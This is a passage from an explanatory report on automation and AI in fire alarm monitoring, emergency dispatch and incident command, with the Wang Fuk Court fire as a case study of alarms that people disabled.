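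Even so, two minutes can matter. Fire engineers often assume that a growing fire's heat output rises with the square of time. On that assumption, if crews arrive after eight minutes instead of ten, the heat output is (8/10)² = 64% as high, unless sprinklers or a lack of air have already limited the fire. The main new risk is that a wrong address in the customer's record now reaches the dispatcher without two people discussing it. The software should check each address against the dispatch centre's map and have the operator telephone when the two don't match.

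### Who may acknowledge an alarm

More alarms now reach the supervising station through cloud services. According to Security Sales & Integration, the 2025 edition of NFPA 72 defines an "auxiliary service provider" as an intermediary that receives a building's signals, "modifies or manipulates" them and passes them on. The station cannot receive the signals without this provider. The provider might simply convert the signals to another format, but it could also run a machine-learning model that relabels an alarm as a fault before any operator sees it.

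A new paragraph in the same edition, 26.6.3.2.1, allows only the supervising station to acknowledge alarm, supervisory and trouble signals. The Security Sales & Integration column *Inside the 2025 Edition of NFPA 72, Part 5* (2025) concludes from this that "a human must be involved in the process" and that the standard is not ready for AI to take over signal handling completely.

The committee record gives little support for that reading. NFPA (2023) contains three proposals, from employees of Ericsson, AT&T and the testing company UL Solutions, to require that acknowledgements sent to the building "shall only be initiated by the supervising station". The committee replaced them with its own revision. It said that certified equipment would make alarms more reliable and that the code should separate the building's equipment from the service provider's. It did not mention human operators or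 AI.

An acknowledgement in this sense is a reply to the transmitter, which tries again if it gets none. If a cloud server sent the reply and then crashed before passing the alarm on, the transmitter would stop trying even though nobody at the station had seen the alarm. Requiring the reply to come from the station prevents this, whether a person or a machine sends it. In older telephone-based systems, the station's receiver sent the reply automatically as a tone.

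A separate rule better supports the columnist's conclusion. Paragraph 26.3.7.2 requires that handling signals be the primary duty of operators in a supervising station, which implies that the station has operators. According to the column, the 2025 edition only split this older requirement into two paragraphs. An unstaffed station would be hard to reconcile with the requirement. But a station could probably use a model to sort incoming alarms or draft the message to the dispatch centre and comply with both rules, provided that an operator still handled the signals.

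### When the fire service waits for a person

Many fire services no longer send a crew to every automatic alarm. By early 2024, at least 42 British services had policies of not attending some of these alarms, according to *Unwanted Fire Call Signals (AFA)* (Pugsley and Powell, 2024). London, then the only metropolitan service in the country that still attended every automatic alarm at any hour, based its own non-attendance policy on that report.

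London Fire Brigade had tried milder measures first. From 2009 its control staff questioned callers who reported an automatic alarm, except alarm-monitoring companies. The brigade also charged owners for repeated false alarms, but suspended the charges in 2017 because of challenges to its invoices. False alarms still averaged 21% more a year in 2019–2022 than in the previous four years.

London's fire commissioner, Andy Roe, signed the new policy on automatic fire alarms on 20 March 2024, and it took effect on 29 October (London Fire Brigade, *Keeping Communities Safe*, 2024). Between 7am and 8.30pm, crews do not go to an automatic alarm in most non-residential buildings unless someone also calls to confirm a fire. At night they go to all such alarms. The brigade's *Automatic fire alarms* lists the exemptions from the daytime rule, which include homes, hospitals, care homes, hotels, hostels,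 prisons, schools, nurseries, listed heritage buildings and sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances.

The argument for the policy is that very few of these alarms are fires, about half of one per cent according to Pugsley and Powell. They also report 127 collisions between April 2022 and October 2023 involving brigade vehicles travelling to automatic alarms. That is about 80 a year, or very roughly one for every 600 call-outs, so the 10,000 fewer call-outs they expected each year might prevent about 17 collisions a year.

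Their estimate of the time saved looks too high. It is based on the brigade freeing all 23,500 staff hours it spent on non-residential alarms in a year, about an hour and a half per alarm. At that rate, 10,000 fewer call-outs would free about 15,000 hours. The 10,000 figure also comes from an earlier proposal whose hours ended at 6pm and which had fewer exemptions.

Pugsley and Powell call weekends "very low risk" because only 0.06% of 86,405 automatic alarms over five years were for weekend fires between 7am and 8.30pm that crews had to put out and nobody else reported. That is still about 52 fires, or ten a year. The early evening adds about 17 over the five years and the hour from 7am about eight, with some overlap. Most may have been small, since the count includes any fire that a crew extinguished. Under the new policy, however, these fires could burn until someone notices them.

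So far, published results show only a modest fall in the workload. The insurer AXA reports 52,000 false calls from automatic alarms in the year to March 2024. The brigade attended 47,500 automatic alarm calls in 2025, 34% of all its incidents. The two figures do not count quite the same thing, and both include exempt buildings and night-time calls. Neither shows whether any fire grew larger because crews were waiting for a call.

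The policy moves the decision to send a crew from the dispatch centre to people in the building. Pugsley and Powell assume that most buildings will have staff on site during these hours who can confirm an alarm. AXA has told London businesses to review their fire risk assessments and staff training in response. Someone in an office now has to find out whether there is a fire and report it, and the maintenance worker in the First Interstate tower died doing that. An employee who sees smoke under a door knows enough to call the fire service and should not open the door to make sure.

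Dispatch to these buildings used to be automatic in practice but now requires consent, and in a locked office on a Sunday there may be nobody to give it. A veto rule would work better there. The supervising station could telephone the building's contacts, and the brigade would send one engine unless someone explained the alarm within, say, five minutes. This would bring back some false call-outs, but mostly to empty buildings, where nobody else is likely to discover a fire early.

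Cameras could also help. The brigade asks in its policy for a call from "someone" but does not say the caller must be in the building, so an operator who saw flames on live video could call as a witness without sending anyone towards the smoke. However, alarm companies cannot count on crews coming automatically, because London Fire Brigade (2025) says it will consider every daytime alarm call from a commercial building before responding, and warns the companies not to assume exemptions.

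### AI on the emergency line

If crews wait for a person to call, someone has to answer promptly. According to the Hawaiian minutes, 77% of American emergency communications centres have fewer staff than they are authorised to employ. Los Angeles police dispatchers receive an average of 332 emergency calls an hour, and 92 dispatcher posts were vacant in October 2025, according to the City of Los Angeles (2026). The dispatchers aim to answer 90% of emergency calls within 15 seconds.

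Voice agents, which are programs that hold a spoken conversation, could take over routine calls. A standard queueing formula shows how much this might help. If a centre has N call-takers and calls arrive at random, the share of callers who wait longer than t is

P × e^(−(N − a)t/h),

where h is the average length of a call, a is the average number of calls in progress, and P is the chance that every call-taker is busy. The formula for P is

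P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + B), with B = (aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − a).

The table applies this to an invented centre with four call-takers and 60 calls an hour, each lasting three minutes.

| Calls a voice agent handles | Average calls in progress with staff | Callers answered by staff within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 53% |
| One-third | 2 | 85% |
| Half | 1.5 | 94% |

Removing a third of the calls cuts the share of long waits from 47% to 15%, because queues grow rapidly when staff are nearly always busy. The benefit depends on the same people answering both emergency and routine calls. ASAP also shortens waits by removing calls from alarm companies.

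The danger is that someone reports an emergency on a non-emergency line and the AI agent does not transfer the call to staff. Los Angeles counts loud radios, loud construction and car alarms as non-emergencies. Someone might report "an alarm that has been going for 20 minutes across the road" as a noise complaint when it is a fire alarm in an empty office and nobody else has called. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 calls to the non-emergency line are emergencies, and the agent recognises 95% of these and wrongly transfers 5% of the rest. Staff would receive 590 calls instead of 10,000, but the agent would fail to transfer five emergencies. A fixed rule could reduce the number of missed emergencies by transferring any caller who mentions smoke, burning or a building alarm, or who asks for a person.

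Other tools assist a human call-taker, such as transcription software, which turns the caller's speech into text and helps a dispatcher who missed a word. Developers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This rate gives every error equal weight. If the software transcribes floor "fifteen" as "fifty" in a 20-word call, the error rate is only 5%, but the crew goes to the wrong floor. A better test for fire calls would count errors in addresses, floor numbers and the word "not".

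Translation software adds another step that can fail. If transcription and translation each preserve the critical details in 95% of calls, about 90% of calls get through both steps with those details intact. This may still be much better than several minutes without an interpreter. The call-taker can catch some errors by having the software read the address back in the caller's language.

Triage software goes further and suggests the type and urgency of the incident a caller describes. Firehouse names an AI call centre in Copenhagen and call-routing in dispatch software as examples already in use, but gives no error rates for either. It also describes a failure in a related tool, which ticked "respiratory distress" on one department's ambulance patient records using only the dispatch information, before anyone had reached the patient. Medics began accepting the ticks because it was faster.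 After six months, the medical director noticed that the records looked complete but no longer matched the patients' conditions.

If software labels a call "kitchen fire" after the caller's first sentence, the dispatcher may ask fewer questions and the crew may expect a small fire. The first call from Grenfell Tower reported a kitchen fire, but that description was correct for only the first 15 minutes. Triage software should therefore revise its label as more calls arrive and show the dispatcher the caller's words beside the label.

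### Recommending, adding and withholding crews

Dispatch already follows fixed rules to some extent. Since 2004, London's standard response to an automatic alarm in a commercial building has been to send one fire engine. A learned model could adjust such a response case by case, and how much freedom it should have depends on how it changes the number of crews sent.

Recommending a response is the safest use, because the dispatcher can reject the recommendation. This safeguard weakens if dispatchers get used to accepting recommendations, as the medics did. Firehouse advises departments not to use software that cannot explain its recommendations, and to record why staff override them. Those records would also show whether a dispatcher never overrides the software.

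Sending extra engines is a good candidate for full automation. If four callers from different floors report smoke within a minute, software could send two more engines at once, and a dispatcher could turn them back by radio. Sending them adds a small risk of a collision and weakens cover elsewhere while they are away. If a storm set off dozens of alarms, software that handled each one separately could leave part of a city without engines, so it needs a limit on how many it may send without a dispatcher's approval.

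Downgrading or withholding a response is much riskier, because a mistake may go unnoticed until the fire is large. The model's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose there are 10,000 automatic alarms with no confirming call, 50 of them fires, in line with London's rate of 0.5%. Suppose also that a model uses evidence such as a second detector or sprinkler flow to flag 80% of the fires and 5% of the false alarms.

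| Rule | Crews sent | Fires reached | Runs per fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend every alarm | 10,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Attend only what the model selects | 538 | 40 | 13 |
| Attend none without a call | 0 | 0 | – |

In London offices during the day, where crews otherwise wait for a call, this model would get them to 40 more fires but require 538 extra runs and perhaps cause one more collision. In hospitals, where crews attend every alarm, the same model would leave ten fires without a crew. It should therefore be allowed to send crews where policy would not, but not to withhold a response that policy guarantees. The dispatch centre would also have to keep receiving signals from buildings where it had sent nobody.

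London's policy already withholds crews far more bluntly than any model would, but owners can read the policy and prepare for it. They cannot do that with a model that sends a crew one day and withholds one the next for reasons nobody can explain. The brigade also consulted the public on its policy and, after receiving 261 responses, added schools, nurseries and heritage buildings to the exemptions.

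Simpler software might prevent more harm. When London adopted the policy, its control room had no automatic way to tell whether a building was exempt, according to Pugsley and Powell. A dispatcher could mistake a hostel above a shop for the shop. A checked list of exempt addresses, with a rule to send a crew whenever the building's use is unclear, would deal with that problem without a learned model.

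### Advice to the incident commander

Once crews arrive, software could continue to advise the officer in charge. NFPA Journal (2024) describes a proposed assistant that would read a building's live sensors, draw on thousands of pages of manuals and reports on past fires, and suggest what to do next. The magazine called most such ideas aspirational. David Povlitz, the Arlington fire chief, thought uses at the fire scene, such as tracking firefighters inside a building, might be possible in three to five years, or 2027 to 2029.

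Povlitz expected departments to use AI first for paperwork, such as drafting procedures, and then for budgets, staffing and schedules. An officer has time to correct a bad draft of a leave policy. Jim Pauley, then NFPA's president, accepted that AI could help with many tasks but warned against getting "too enamored too fast". The magazine itself was concerned that chatbots sometimes state false information confidently, which would be hard for a commander to check during a complex fire.

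Firefighters also worry about who else will see the data. Kevin Sofen, a technology adviser who wrote the Firehouse article, worked with one department that put cameras and analytics on its vehicles to improve training. Within weeks, crews assumed that managers were reviewing every call for disciplinary purposes. He warns that firefighters who believe this will game the system or avoid it. If they did this with a tool that tracks people in smoke, a commander might be unable to locate a missing firefighter. Sofen recommends that departments write a policy on what the data is for and let crews see all the data the AI receives.

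He also advises departments to list the decisions AI will never make alone, and suggests life safety, deployment and discipline as candidates. This is sound for tactics inside a burning building, where an order based on a wrong forecast could kill someone before anyone corrects it. But if the rule covered all deployment, it would also stop software from sending the two extra engines when there are reports of smoke on four floors. A narrower rule would let software send more help by itself but require an officer's approval to cancel crews, hold them back or order them into a building.

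Commanders are also likely to find some kinds of advice easier to use than others. "Smoke detector on floor nine, 02:14" is a fact that a crew on the stairs can check. "The ninth-floor lobby will fill with smoke in four minutes" is a forecast, and the officer needs to know how often such forecasts have been wrong. "Withdraw from floor nine" is an instruction that leaves out both the fact and the forecast behind it. If an assistant showed the detector reading first, then the forecast, then the suggestion, the officer could reject the suggestion and still use the reading.

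## How people overrule, misuse and switch off automatic systems

An override works only if people use it when the machine is wrong and leave the machine alone when it's right. People get both wrong. Some have followed a guide that had just led them badly, and others have switched off alarms that would have worked.

### Following a machine that has already failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot during a simulated office fire. Each participant first watched the robot do an ordinary task, and for half of them it navigated badly. Minutes later, fire alarms sounded and artificial smoke appeared. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it navigate badly.

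Because the sample is small, the true share of similar people who would follow the robot could be as low as about 89%, or about 79% among those who had seen it fail. Even at the lower figure, a designer could not rely on occupants to overrule a faulty guide.

The researchers then ran exploratory studies of other kinds of failure. In one condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in. Some of them may have waited beside the robot rather than entered the dark room.

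People might not be so obedient in a real fire. University experiments often recruit students, who are used to following a researcher's instructions. The danger was mild, and participants may have guessed that nobody would let them come to harm. Some may have followed the robot out of politeness to its builders. But real smoke could also make people more obedient, because those who cannot see the exits have little to rely on except the robot.

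Following the robot may also have been reasonable. Suppose a participant is at first 90% sure that the robot is competent. Suppose also that a competent robot performs badly on 20% of tasks and an incompetent one on 80%. After one bad performance, the participant should still be 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%, sure that the robot is competent. Following it might then be safer than taking a familiar route that could be full of smoke. The dark room is harder to justify this way, because participants could see that it had no obvious exit.

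People do not always follow machines. In the hardest GETAWAY trial, about a third of participants left by a nearby exit that the dynamic signs had marked as closed. People may be more willing to overrule a machine when they can see an alternative. If so, a robot that leads people away from the visible exits makes its mistake harder for them to notice.

### Automation bias and the time to take over

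Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on bad advice, as when someone follows a faulty robot, or to do nothing because the machine has given no warning. For example, a resident who smells smoke but hears no alarm may decide that a neighbour has burnt dinner.

People who supervise a machine can also lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens list this with complacency and loss of skill as problems to weigh before automating a task. When something goes wrong, an engineer who has only watched the indicator lamps has to work out which floor the fans are extracting smoke from, while one who has been running them by hand already knows.

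The time to take over therefore includes noticing the problem, understanding it, choosing a response and giving the command. Two fires described earlier give rough figures from real fire desks. In the 2008 office fire, the live order to evacuate the whole building came about 15 minutes after the automatic messages, though the situation was changing during some of that time. In the First Interstate tower, staff reset the first detectors about two minutes after they went off. Neither figure is a controlled measurement. The faster intervention was the harmful one, so speed alone is not a good measure of a takeover.

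How long a person has to correct the system depends on the decision. In the exit-sign example, a correction helped only within about 15 seconds. If a controller takes five seconds to notice the wrong sign, 15 to compare two camera views and five to close the route, the correction comes ten seconds too late. There is more time in the cable-shaft fire. If a commander needs two minutes to understand the panel and the dampers take another 75 seconds to move, about 45 more cubic metres of smoke will pass through the gap. That is worth preventing, but the correction is still useful.

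### When overruling does more harm than good

A person who overrules the machine more often will catch more of its mistakes but will also spoil more of its good decisions. Let a be the share of decisions the machine gets right, h the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the person wrongly overrules. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the person improves the outcome only when

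(1 − a)h > aw.

The table assumes that the person corrects 60% of the machine's errors.

| Machine's decisions that are right | Correct decisions the person can wrongly overrule before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 15% |
| 95% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

A more accurate machine therefore needs a more careful supervisor, although its accuracy gives the supervisor fewer errors to practise on.

The limit is even tighter when an error in one direction does far more harm. In an earlier example, a detector gave 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. Suppose, as before, that a needless alarm does 1 unit of harm and wrongly cancelling a real one does 1,000. A guard who cancelled all 999 false alarms would prevent 999 units of harm, but wrongly cancelling a single real alarm would do more harm than that. A guard who wrongly cancelled 5% of real alarms, the rate assumed in the act-or-wait example, would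 make about five such mistakes.

Cancelling an alarm affects one event, while switching off the system affects every fire until someone restores it.

### Wang Fuk Court

On 26 November 2025, fire spread through seven of the eight towers of Wang Fuk Court, a housing estate in Hong Kong's Tai Po district. It killed 168 people and burned for about 43 hours. Contractors renovating the estate had wrapped the towers in bamboo scaffolding and netting. The alarms were silent because people had cut the power to ordinary equipment, and no AI was at fault.

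On 29 October 2026, the Hong Kong government published a judge-led independent committee's report on the Tai Po fire, with some passages blacked out to protect criminal cases, according to the Information Services Department's *政府公開大埔火災獨立委員會報告* (2026). 星島頭條's *宏福苑報告* (2026) says the report blames a worker's discarded cigarette for starting the fire and the shutdown of fire systems during the works for letting it get out of control. It says the report condemns Will Power Architects and the main contractor, Prestige Construction and Engineering, as the chief culprits. The Irish Times' *Hong Kong leader apologises for deadly Tai Po fire* (2026) says the report also holds four government departments partly responsible.

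Witnesses at the committee's hearings explained how the systems were turned off. Prestige needed to drain the rooftop tanks that supplied water for firefighting. The estate's management company, ISS EastPoint, sent an electrician and a carpenter to help, according to China Daily (2026). The electrician believed the job required turning off the main power to the booster pump. Both men knew that only registered contractors were allowed to handle the fire systems, but they said they did not know that the same power supply fed the alarms. *Tai Po fire* (Chen, 2026) reports that an ISS technician admitted turning off the main switches for both the pump and the alarms.

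None of this was necessary for the tank repairs. According to another China Daily report (2026), a witness from the estate's maintenance contractor said that turning off the individual pump switches would have left the alarms working.

The hydrants and hose reels had been off for more than half a year, since April 2025. A resident of one tower recalled a notice saying the hose reels would be shut down from 7 to 20 April, but they were still off in November. The evidence on the alarms is less exact. The Standard's *Oversight failures exposed as fire safety systems found disabled for months* describes the estate's fire safety system as out of operation for more than six months. According to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026), the maintenance contractor, Victory Fire and Engineering, found the main switches for alarms and pumps off at every block on 19 November. The committee's counsel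 put the number of blocks with their alarms off at seven in his opening address, according to China Daily (2026).

After Victory Fire discovered that the system was off, there was a week in which someone could have turned the switches back on. Its staff asked ISS for the official shutdown notices, but ISS could not produce them. Victory Fire's director told ISS that the system was off but took the matter no further. According to RTHK (2026), he said it was industry practice "to not teach others how to do their job" and felt that he "had already done too much". One of his colleagues assumed that the other contractor knew what it had switched off, and did not check with the Fire Services Department.

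Prestige had hired that other contractor, China Status Development and Engineering, to file the shutdown notices. China Status sent nobody to inspect the system and did not question whether the shutdown was needed, according to China Daily (2026). One of its directors admitted that it had acted as a "rubber stamp". The Standard reports that its notice did not declare that the alarms were off, so the Fire Services Department could not have learned this from the form. But the department knew that the estate's hydrants and hoses had been out of service for months. One of its assistant directors called ISS's action unlawful and admitted that the department had made no extra surprise inspections during the works, according to TVB News' *Wang Fuk Court fire inquiry* (2026).

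ISS's lawyer later called it "pitiful" that an unqualified technician had turned off the switch, but said the main problems were that China Status's staff were absent and that Victory Fire did not report what it found. The government's counsel mainly blamed the "deceit, inaction and deliberate omissions of private actors". The committee's counsel, Victor Dawes, replied that the government had created an "honour system" in which contractors regulated themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong wraps up probe into ‘preventable’ deadly fire* (2026).

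Dawes has the stronger argument about the alarms. ISS was at fault for cutting the power, but a safety system has to allow for workers making that mistake. If five parties had each had an independent, even chance of noticing and acting, all five would have failed only once in 32 times. But they were not independent, because each assumed that somebody else had checked.

### Would working alarms have saved lives?

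China Status's director argued through his lawyer, Aaron Chan, that switching off the alarms was not the sole reason for the deaths. Chan said that residents of Wang Cheong House, the first tower to burn, would have had less than ten minutes to escape even with a prompt warning, according to Wong (2026) in the South China Morning Post. He also pointed to the foam boards over the windows and the damaged escape routes. The committee's chairman, Justice David Lok, called the comments "hardly acceptable".

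The timeline in *It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (Apps, 2026) makes it possible to test Chan's claim. A camera in a bicycle shed recorded faint smoke at 2.33 p.m. Another recorded a man shouting at 2.42 about whoever had been smoking and set things alight, then screaming at 2.46. A resident telephoned the fire service at 2.50. The scaffolding wrap caught fire at around 2.58, and flames reached the roof in under a minute. Workers had made openings from the scaffolding into the stairwells, and residents said black smoke filled both staircases almost at once.

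The table assumes that someone operated a working call point at one of these moments and that residents took four minutes to start moving, the figure used earlier for a plain alarm in an office. It also assumes that a fit adult takes 15 seconds a storey and a slow walker 30, with no queues.

| Alarm sounds | Time until the stairs fill | Highest storey a fit adult could leave from | Highest storey a slow walker could leave from |
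|---|---|---|---|
| 2.42 | 16 minutes | All 31 | 24 |
| 2.46 | 12 minutes | All 31 | 16 |
| 2.50 | 8 minutes | 16 | 8 |

Chan's figure fits an alarm at 2.50, but someone had noticed the fire eight minutes before that. Even at 2.50, people on the lower floors could have got out. These estimates are rough. Families might have taken longer than office workers to start moving. If all 575 or so residents of an average tower had been at home, they would also have needed about six minutes to pass through two stair doors, at 50 people a minute through each.

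The residents' ages support part of Chan's case. About 37% of residents were over 65, but people aged 65 or older made up 68% of the dead, and many of them might have needed help on the stairs. The alarm also might not have sounded early. The fire began outdoors, where an indoor detector might have missed it, so the warning would have depended on someone operating a call point. Some residents later operated call points and said they heard nothing.

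A late alarm can also put people in danger. After 2.58, an alarm in Wang Cheong House could have sent people out of their flats into smoke-filled stairs.

But Chan's ten minutes apply only to the first tower. The fire then spread to six others, whose residents had more time. The foam boards that Chan blamed also covered those residents' windows, so they couldn't see out and an audible warning mattered more. Working alarms would probably have saved lives, though nobody can say how many. The netting may have affected the size of the disaster more than the alarms did. Dawes said in a submission that the fire might have gone out by itself if the netting had been fire-retardant.

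### Make protection easy to add and hard to remove

At Wang Fuk Court, one unqualified person could disable a tower's alarm at a switch, about as easily as raising an alarm. The written rule reserved the job for registered contractors, but the ISS workers knew this and switched the alarms off anyway. A lock that only the registered contractor could open would have protected the alarms better than the rule did.

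Requiring a second person's approval can also make removal harder, but China Status shows the weakness of this check. If the second person approves 95% of bad requests, the check stops only one in 20. The approver should have to visit the equipment and record which switches are off, since people can sign a form without looking at the equipment.

The rule works well for alarms, because a needless alarm usually does little harm, and for exit doors, which anyone should be able to unlock. It fails for extinguishing gas, because adding protection against the fire can endanger a person in the room, so a gas system's abort switch has to be easy to reach. It also doesn't suit smoke fans, because neither ON nor OFF is always safer, and the firefighters' panel rightly lets crews select either with equal ease.

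The user interface of a learned model also should not offer a quick way to remove the ordinary detectors from service. Otherwise, an owner annoyed by the model's false alarms might switch off the whole system.

### Make disablements end, and report them outside

A disablement should expire, leave a record and be visible to someone outside the building. Hong Kong already had a version of this rule. Contractors had to notify the Fire Services Department of any shutdown expected to last more than 24 hours and renew the notice every 14 days, according to RTHK (2026). China Status applied for an extension 85 times. China Daily reports 16 filings, about the number needed for one shutdown starting on 7 April, so the higher figure may count blocks or systems separately. Whichever figure is right, the repeated notices did not get the hoses back in service.

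The deadline was recorded only in the paperwork, so the equipment stayed off when it passed. A timer in the control unit can restore a smoke detector at the end of the working day unless someone at the panel extends the disablement. Dust from the day's work might then set the detector off, but that risk is acceptable because the detector protects people overnight. Restoring other equipment automatically would be dangerous. A pump could run dry if it started with its tank empty, and a gas system could discharge on workers still in the room. For these, the timer should sound a warning that grows harder to ignore and reaches more senior people.

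Renewals should also become harder to get. If each renewal carried a 10% chance of a surprise visit, the chance of at least one visit over 16 renewals would have been about 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A rule requiring a visit at the third renewal would have sent an inspector on 19 May, more than six months before the fire. If the alarms still had power then, the inspector might have found only the hydrants and hoses off, but that was reason enough to ask why a two-week job had taken six weeks.

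The equipment itself should report its status to people outside the building. A transmitter with its own battery could send a regular signal to a supervising station, which would treat an hour without a signal as a fault. At Wang Fuk Court, this would have revealed within an hour a loss of power that lasted at least a week. The station's software could then have checked the shutdown notice against the equipment that was off. The notice left out the alarms, and a fixed rule could have flagged the difference without AI.

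Such signals would not be rare. At a liaison meeting in February 2024, officials told contractors that a closed sprinkler valve had caused half of the failed tests they discussed (Hong Kong Fire Services Department, *Summary of Notes of Liaison Meeting*, 2024). Staff at a station that received hundreds of valve signals a week might start to ignore them. It would help if each disablement had one named person, with a telephone number, who was responsible for it until the equipment was working again. At Wang Fuk Court, the director of Victory Fire notified a company, but nobody there was required to reply.

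Fire crews need the list as well. Shi (2026) reports in *Fire commanders admit to evacuation gaps with inactive alarms* that commanders who arrived at the estate did not know which systems were off. A dispatcher with the station's list could have read it to them on the way, and they would have known from the start that they had to warn residents by other means. A tag on the panel is a cheaper aid. Hammerberg reports that the 2022 edition of NFPA 72, the American fire alarm code, added recommendations for colour-coded tags that let an inspector see a system's condition at a glance. However, a tag is out of date if nobody changes it when the system's condition changes, and a crew has to reach the panel to read it.

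### Let one control do one thing

At Wang Fuk Court, a worker who meant to stop only the pump unknowingly silenced the alarms too. Separate power supplies, or a battery in the control unit together with a loud fault signal, would have made the mistake harmless or at least noticeable.

In this rule, "one thing" should mean one purpose as the user understands it. A literal reading would conflict with sensible designs, such as the single switch for a whole smoke zone and the single command that closes an exit, where the user has one purpose and the software works out the steps. A control breaks the rule when it also does something the user did not intend and would not expect.

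Software makes such breaches easy. A button marked "maintenance mode" might stop a camera model from raising alarms, keep the lifts in service and suppress messages to the supervising station. A technician cleaning a camera needs only the first of these effects. Designers can test the labels by asking people who have never seen the system what each control does and comparing their answers with the cause-and-effect matrix. If half of them leave out an effect, the designers need to split the control or label it more clearly.

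Controls can also be split into too many switches. Someone who must operate 12 switches to isolate one floor may miss one, or look for the main switch that does it all at once, which was the appeal of the main switch in Hong Kong. The safest arrangement is a single command for each common job, such as "isolate tank pump", that lists what it will turn off and affects nothing else.

### Show why the system acted

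People can judge an automatic action better if they can see the reason for it. For example, a sign that reads "Exit closed: smoke at north door" gives occupants a reason they can check, unlike a bare arrow.

In the robot experiment, seeing the robot fail did not stop anyone from following it, which suggests that information about a machine's reliability may not be enough. Showing people a reason as they decide might work better than relying on their memory of earlier performance, but the experiment did not test this. Reasons could also increase misplaced trust, because a fluent explanation sounds convincing even when the sensor behind it is faulty. A display should therefore give the observation, its location and its age, since "Temperature sensor 14, 61°C, ten seconds ago" is more useful to a sceptical officer than a paragraph about the model's reasoning.

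A display also needs to show why a system is not acting. A guard looking at a dark panel cannot tell whether there is no fire or no power. Nobody at Wang Fuk Court thought to ask whether the alarms were disabled, and a screen showing "alarms disabled on floors 1 to 31 since 7 April" would make asking unnecessary. The screen needs a separate power supply so that it stays on when the rest of the system loses power.

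### Silencing and resetting from elsewhere

Staff use three commands on a sounding alarm, and they are easy to confuse.

| Command | Immediate effect | What should happen if there is a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The sirens stop, but the panel still shows the alarm | A new detector signal starts the sirens again |
| Reset | The panel clears the alarm and returns to normal | Any detector that still senses smoke raises the alarm again |
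| Disable | The chosen equipment stops acting | Nothing, until someone restores it |

Silencing sirens should be quick, because crews often need to hear each other, while disabling should be slow. Resetting falls between the two, because it does no lasting damage but lets someone dismiss the same fire repeatedly. In the First Interstate tower, staff reset detectors twice. If the panel had blocked a second reset within ten minutes unless someone reported from the floor, the alarm would have stayed active from 10:34, three minutes before the first outside caller reached the fire service. This rule would also prolong nuisance alarms, such as one set off by an insect, but staff could silence them while someone went to look.

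Building managers can now give some of these commands remotely. The 2022 edition of NFPA 72 introduced changes on remote access for resetting, silencing, operating emergency controls and updating software, which Hammerberg describes as part of the background to the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition moved its cybersecurity material from an annex into a chapter of the code, which matters because an intruder could use the same commands. Many American jurisdictions adopt new editions slowly, so the rules that apply to a building may be older than its equipment.

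With remote access, a specialist can read the exact detector and its history within seconds, while a night guard may know only how to press "reset". An empty building may have no guard. But the specialist cannot smell smoke or see round a corner, and may be handling alarms in several buildings at once. With remote reset, someone in another city could also make the First Interstate mistake, which required someone at the building's own desk.

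Remote users should therefore be able to sound an alarm, call the fire service and read the panel without restriction. They should be able to silence or reset the alarm only after someone at the building confirms that there is no fire, or a clear live picture of the detector's surroundings shows none. They should not be able to disable detection. The drawback is that an engineer must sometimes travel to a building to isolate one dirty detector, and the sirens may sound again before the engineer arrives. The same limits should apply to a model that gives commands through the remote connection.

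Owners will look for ways round any restriction if the alarm causes harm. The 2025 code offers one remedy, a "restricted audible mode" for places where loud sounds could hurt the people who live or work there, such as services for autistic people. A suitable signal gives staff less reason to switch the alarm off.

### Practising for a wrong or silent system

Ordinary fire drills train people to obey the system, because the alarm sounds, everybody leaves by the marked exit, and the system's directions are always correct. Even after 20 such drills, occupants have had no practice in doubting a sign, and staff at the panel have had no practice in taking over from the system.

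Some exercises should therefore include a fault. An instructor can replay an old alarm on a training screen, make the model give a 2% fire probability for a room with a fire in it, and see whether the guard still sends for help. The instructor needs to repeat the test. If a guard would be misled 20% of the time, five exercises have only a 67% chance of exposing the weakness, while 14 have a 96% chance. A manager could run 14 in just over a year by holding a short exercise each month, and should vary the fault so that staff do not learn to expect a particular one.

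Some exercises should start without an alarm. Firefighters told the Hong Kong committee that they had no official guidelines for evacuating people when alarms fail. Building staff can work out in advance who will knock on which doors, who has a loudhailer and which residents cannot manage the stairs. In a tower like Wang Cheong House, where stairs filled with smoke within a minute, the exercise should include deciding when not to send people out.

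Alarm equipment also needs regular testing. After the fire, the Hong Kong Government announced that industry and other parties had agreed to promote voluntary alarm tests, which include checking that call points are intact and can set off the alarm. Testing a call point every month would have revealed a dead system within a month. Leaving the tests voluntary is a weakness because the owners whose systems most need testing are the most likely to skip it.

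A guard who has seen many planted faults during exercises may mistake a real fire for another test and lose minutes before responding. Instructors should run exercises on a separate screen that is clearly marked for training, and the live panel should never show an alarm that staff are free to ignore.

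## What happens when sensors, networks or models fail

Equipment can also stop working without anyone switching it off. A fire can burn through a cable, dust can coat a detector, and an internet provider can have an outage during an evacuation. Engineers have to decide beforehand how the system will detect each fault, how the building's systems will respond and who needs to be told.

### Stopping safely or keeping going

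Some equipment has a position that protects people even when the equipment has no power or instructions. A magnetic exit lock, for example, releases when its current stops. Engineers call this failing safe. Other equipment protects people only while it runs, so it has to keep working after a fault.

Suppose, for example, that a stair fan stops while the fire's heat raises the pressure on the fire floor by 10 Pa. By the flow formula used earlier, about three cubic metres of smoke a minute would leak into the stairs around one closed door. An open door could let through 300 cubic metres a minute if nothing else resisted the flow.

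| Equipment | What it should do after a fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic exit lock | Unlock | People can leave |
| Held-open fire door | Close | It holds back smoke, and people can still push it open |
| Extinguishing gas valve | Stay shut | A needless release could kill someone |
| Stair fan | Keep running | Smoke enters the stairs without it |
| Sirens | Keep working | People may take silence to mean that there is no fire |
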